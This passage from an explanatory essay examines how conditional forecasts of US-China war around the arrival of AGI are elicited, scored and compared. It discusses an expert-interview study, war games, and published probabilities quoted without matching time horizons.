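The researchers used this to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question about a shocking event scores low if the event is very unlikely. Suppose the forecaster with a 6.8% overall chance of war thinks a military strike on a data centre has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 50%. Learning whether it happened would move the forecast by 0.9 percentage points on average. An event with a 30% chance that raised the forecast only to 12% would move it by 3.1 points on average, so it would be more useful to ask about. This average movement is a simpler measure than the study's, but it works on the same principle.

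The researchers compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. For 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

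The study is good evidence that asking experts what would change their minds produces more useful questions, though platforms don't choose their questions for this purpose. It is much weaker evidence about the conditional probabilities, because eight people made very quick forecasts about unlikely and distant events. The experts were all highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study couldn't separate the effect of expertise from that of prior opinion.

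McCaslin and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 10% threshold for a plausible event could be conditional on an earlier event in the tree. If the earlier event has a 10% chance, and the later event has a 10% chance given the earlier one, the later event has only a 1% chance of happening by that route. Someone who quoted the later event's 10% without its condition would overstate that chance tenfold.

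Averaging conditional forecasts across people can cause a larger error. The experts had answered different sets of questions, so the researchers estimated the group's conditional risk by multiplying its average extinction forecast, 17%, by the average factor by which an event changed people's forecasts. Suppose one expert forecasts a 1% risk of extinction and another forecasts 33%, which also average 17%. If an event would raise the first forecast to 5% and leave the second unchanged, the average factor is three, and this method gives a conditional risk of 51%. The experts' actual conditional forecasts average 19%. The researchers warn that their group averages can differ quite a lot from what the individual answers show.

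McCaslin and colleagues suggest trying the method on other subjects, and it would suit great-power war well. Interviewees could name events by 2030 that would make them double or halve their estimated probability of war by 2050. Likely candidates are a government announcing that its rival is close to AGI, or an agreement that lets each side inspect the other's data centres. But the study took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend asking fewer questions next time.

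### Why nobody can check these forecasts soon

Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones because the platform usually cancels the question if the condition fails. For example, a forecast of the chance of war if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030 gets no score if AGI arrives in 2028. Carelessness then doesn't hurt the forecaster's score, so forecasters who think the condition is unlikely have the least reason to consider the question carefully.

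Even scoring a forecast would tell us little about its accuracy. Suppose the true chance of a world war within five years after AGI is 16%, and one forecaster says 16% while another says 8%. If no war happens, which is 84% likely, the forecaster who said 8% gets the better score under the usual rule, which penalises the square of the error. The more accurate forecaster would probably score better over a hundred similar questions, but the first arrival of AGI gives us only one.

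Some forecasting tournaments avoid waiting for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to try now, though it can reward them for sharing the other group's mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues propose a different partial check. As their questions reach their deadlines, starting in 2030, researchers can see whether the forecasters change their minds about extinction as much as they expected to. This would test whether people know how evidence affects their own views, decades before anyone could test the views themselves.

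Metaculus' series offers no prize money, and many of its questions have few participants. In October 2026 the questions about world GDP per capita had 17 and 18 forecasters, and one about deaths from infectious disease had 14. The organiser thought readers should accept the crowd's forecast on short-term geopolitical questions, but look at the forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to some of the long-term ones. That caution seems right for the 8%, which is a reasonable summary of what a few dozen interested people believed but shouldn't be treated by modellers as a measurement.

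### What a war game can add

The 2026 report *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, listed in RAND's *Abby Doll — Publications*, covers a game called Breakwater about the competition between the two countries over AI. Judging by its title, the purpose is to explore what could make the rivalry unstable, which is different from estimating how likely war is.

War games are useful for finding possible triggers of war. Players acting as governments may react to each other in ways that no single analyst would have thought of, or find that a policy that looked safe frightens the other side. But the share of games that end in war is conditional on the starting crisis the designers chose, so it isn't the unconditional probability of war.

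Suppose a research team played a war game ten times and three of the games ended in war. If a crisis like the one in the game had a 2% chance of happening each year, and real leaders behaved like the players, the results would support a 0.6% annual risk of war from that kind of crisis. But with only ten games, the 95% confidence interval for the share that end in war runs from about 7% to 65%. The players also don't face the consequences that real leaders would face if they chose wrongly. A modeller can use a game to decide which routes to war to include, but has to find the probabilities elsewhere.

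### Published figures that lost their dates

Even careful forecasts can mislead when compared side by side. *Composite model* (2026), an anonymous web page, estimates a 45% chance of a major great-power war by 2050. It compares this with the investor Ray Dalio's estimate of a 50% chance of a "hot world war" within about ten years and Metaculus's estimate of a 35% chance of a third world war before 2050. It concludes that pessimists and crowd forecasts "cluster at 30–50%".

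The word "cluster" is a mistake, because the forecasts are far apart once they cover the same period. Dalio's 50% chance over ten years corresponds to 6.9% a year, and the 35% chance from mid-2026 to 2050 corresponds to 1.8%. Over ten years, the chances are 50% and 17%. Over the whole period to 2050, they are about 80% and 35% if Dalio's rate stays constant. If Dalio thinks the danger will fall after ten years, the 80% is too high, but the chance by 2050 can't be lower than 50%. The page gives both horizons in its table and stresses that the forecasts are far apart, so a careful reader can correct the comparison.

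The date of a forecast also matters. The page gave 35% for the Metaculus question in June 2026, but the forecast was 22% in September. Anyone who quoted the 35% in September would have overstated the forecast by more than half, whether the crowd had changed its mind or the page had used an old number.

The 45% is also hard to place among the five kinds of figure. Its author multiplied a historical rate of about 1% a year by three to six to allow for debt, political polarisation, trade barriers, military spending and US-China rivalry. The result looks like an estimate of war without AI's effects because AI isn't on that list, but the author also calibrated the model against published forecasts. The 45%, like Clare's one in three, therefore probably includes some of the risk from AI and is a poor basis for a background rate.

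The same page also describes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate inconsistently. Its table gives a 0.1% chance per century of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, but its headline calls this the risk of extinction. An existential catastrophe also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so the chance of extinction alone would be lower than 0.1% per century, and the chance of extinction by 2050 would be lower still.

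*World War 3 Probability 2026*, a blog post, has a similar problem with dates. It reports that traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 12% chance of a major conflict in 2026 involving three or more great powers, and that Metaculus "sits at 8.3%", but it doesn't name the Metaculus question or its deadline. If the 8.3% was for 2026 alone, the two forecasts were fairly close. If it was for the period to 2050, it averages less than 0.4% a year, and Polymarket's figure for 2026 was more than 30 times as high.

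The post adds that these numbers are higher than at any time since 1983 and 1984, when Western intelligence agencies privately put the yearly chance of a nuclear exchange at 5–8%. But a conflict among three great powers needn't involve nuclear weapons, so the post is comparing the chances of two different events. It also asks whether the markets are overreacting to news coverage. A corrected version would say that Polymarket gave 12% for one kind of war in one year, and would leave out the 8.3% until it could identify the question that figure came from.

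### What a war estimate needs to state

A reader can use an estimate of war risk, or convert it into another kind, only if the forecaster gives the following information:

- The event: which states have to fight each other, and how many people have to die.
- The condition: what counts as AGI, whether the forecast also assumes something else (such as no extinction or no pause), and whether it is about learning that AGI has arrived or about making it arrive.
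- The start: when the forecaster made the estimate, and whether a war before AGI counts.
- The horizon: either a fixed date or a number of years after AGI, with a rule for what happens if AGI comes late.
- The timeline weights: how likely AGI is by each date that matters, and how likely war is if AGI doesn't arrive.

For the example at the start of this section, a full statement might be: "As of 1 December 2026, there is a 70% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by the end of 2035. If it does, there is an 8% chance that the United States and China will fight a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths between the start of 2027 and the end of 2035, counting wars that start before or after the AI arrives. If it doesn't, the chance of such a war is 4%." To extend this to 2050, the forecaster would have to spread the remaining 30% over later dates and estimate the risk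 of war in the years after AGI.
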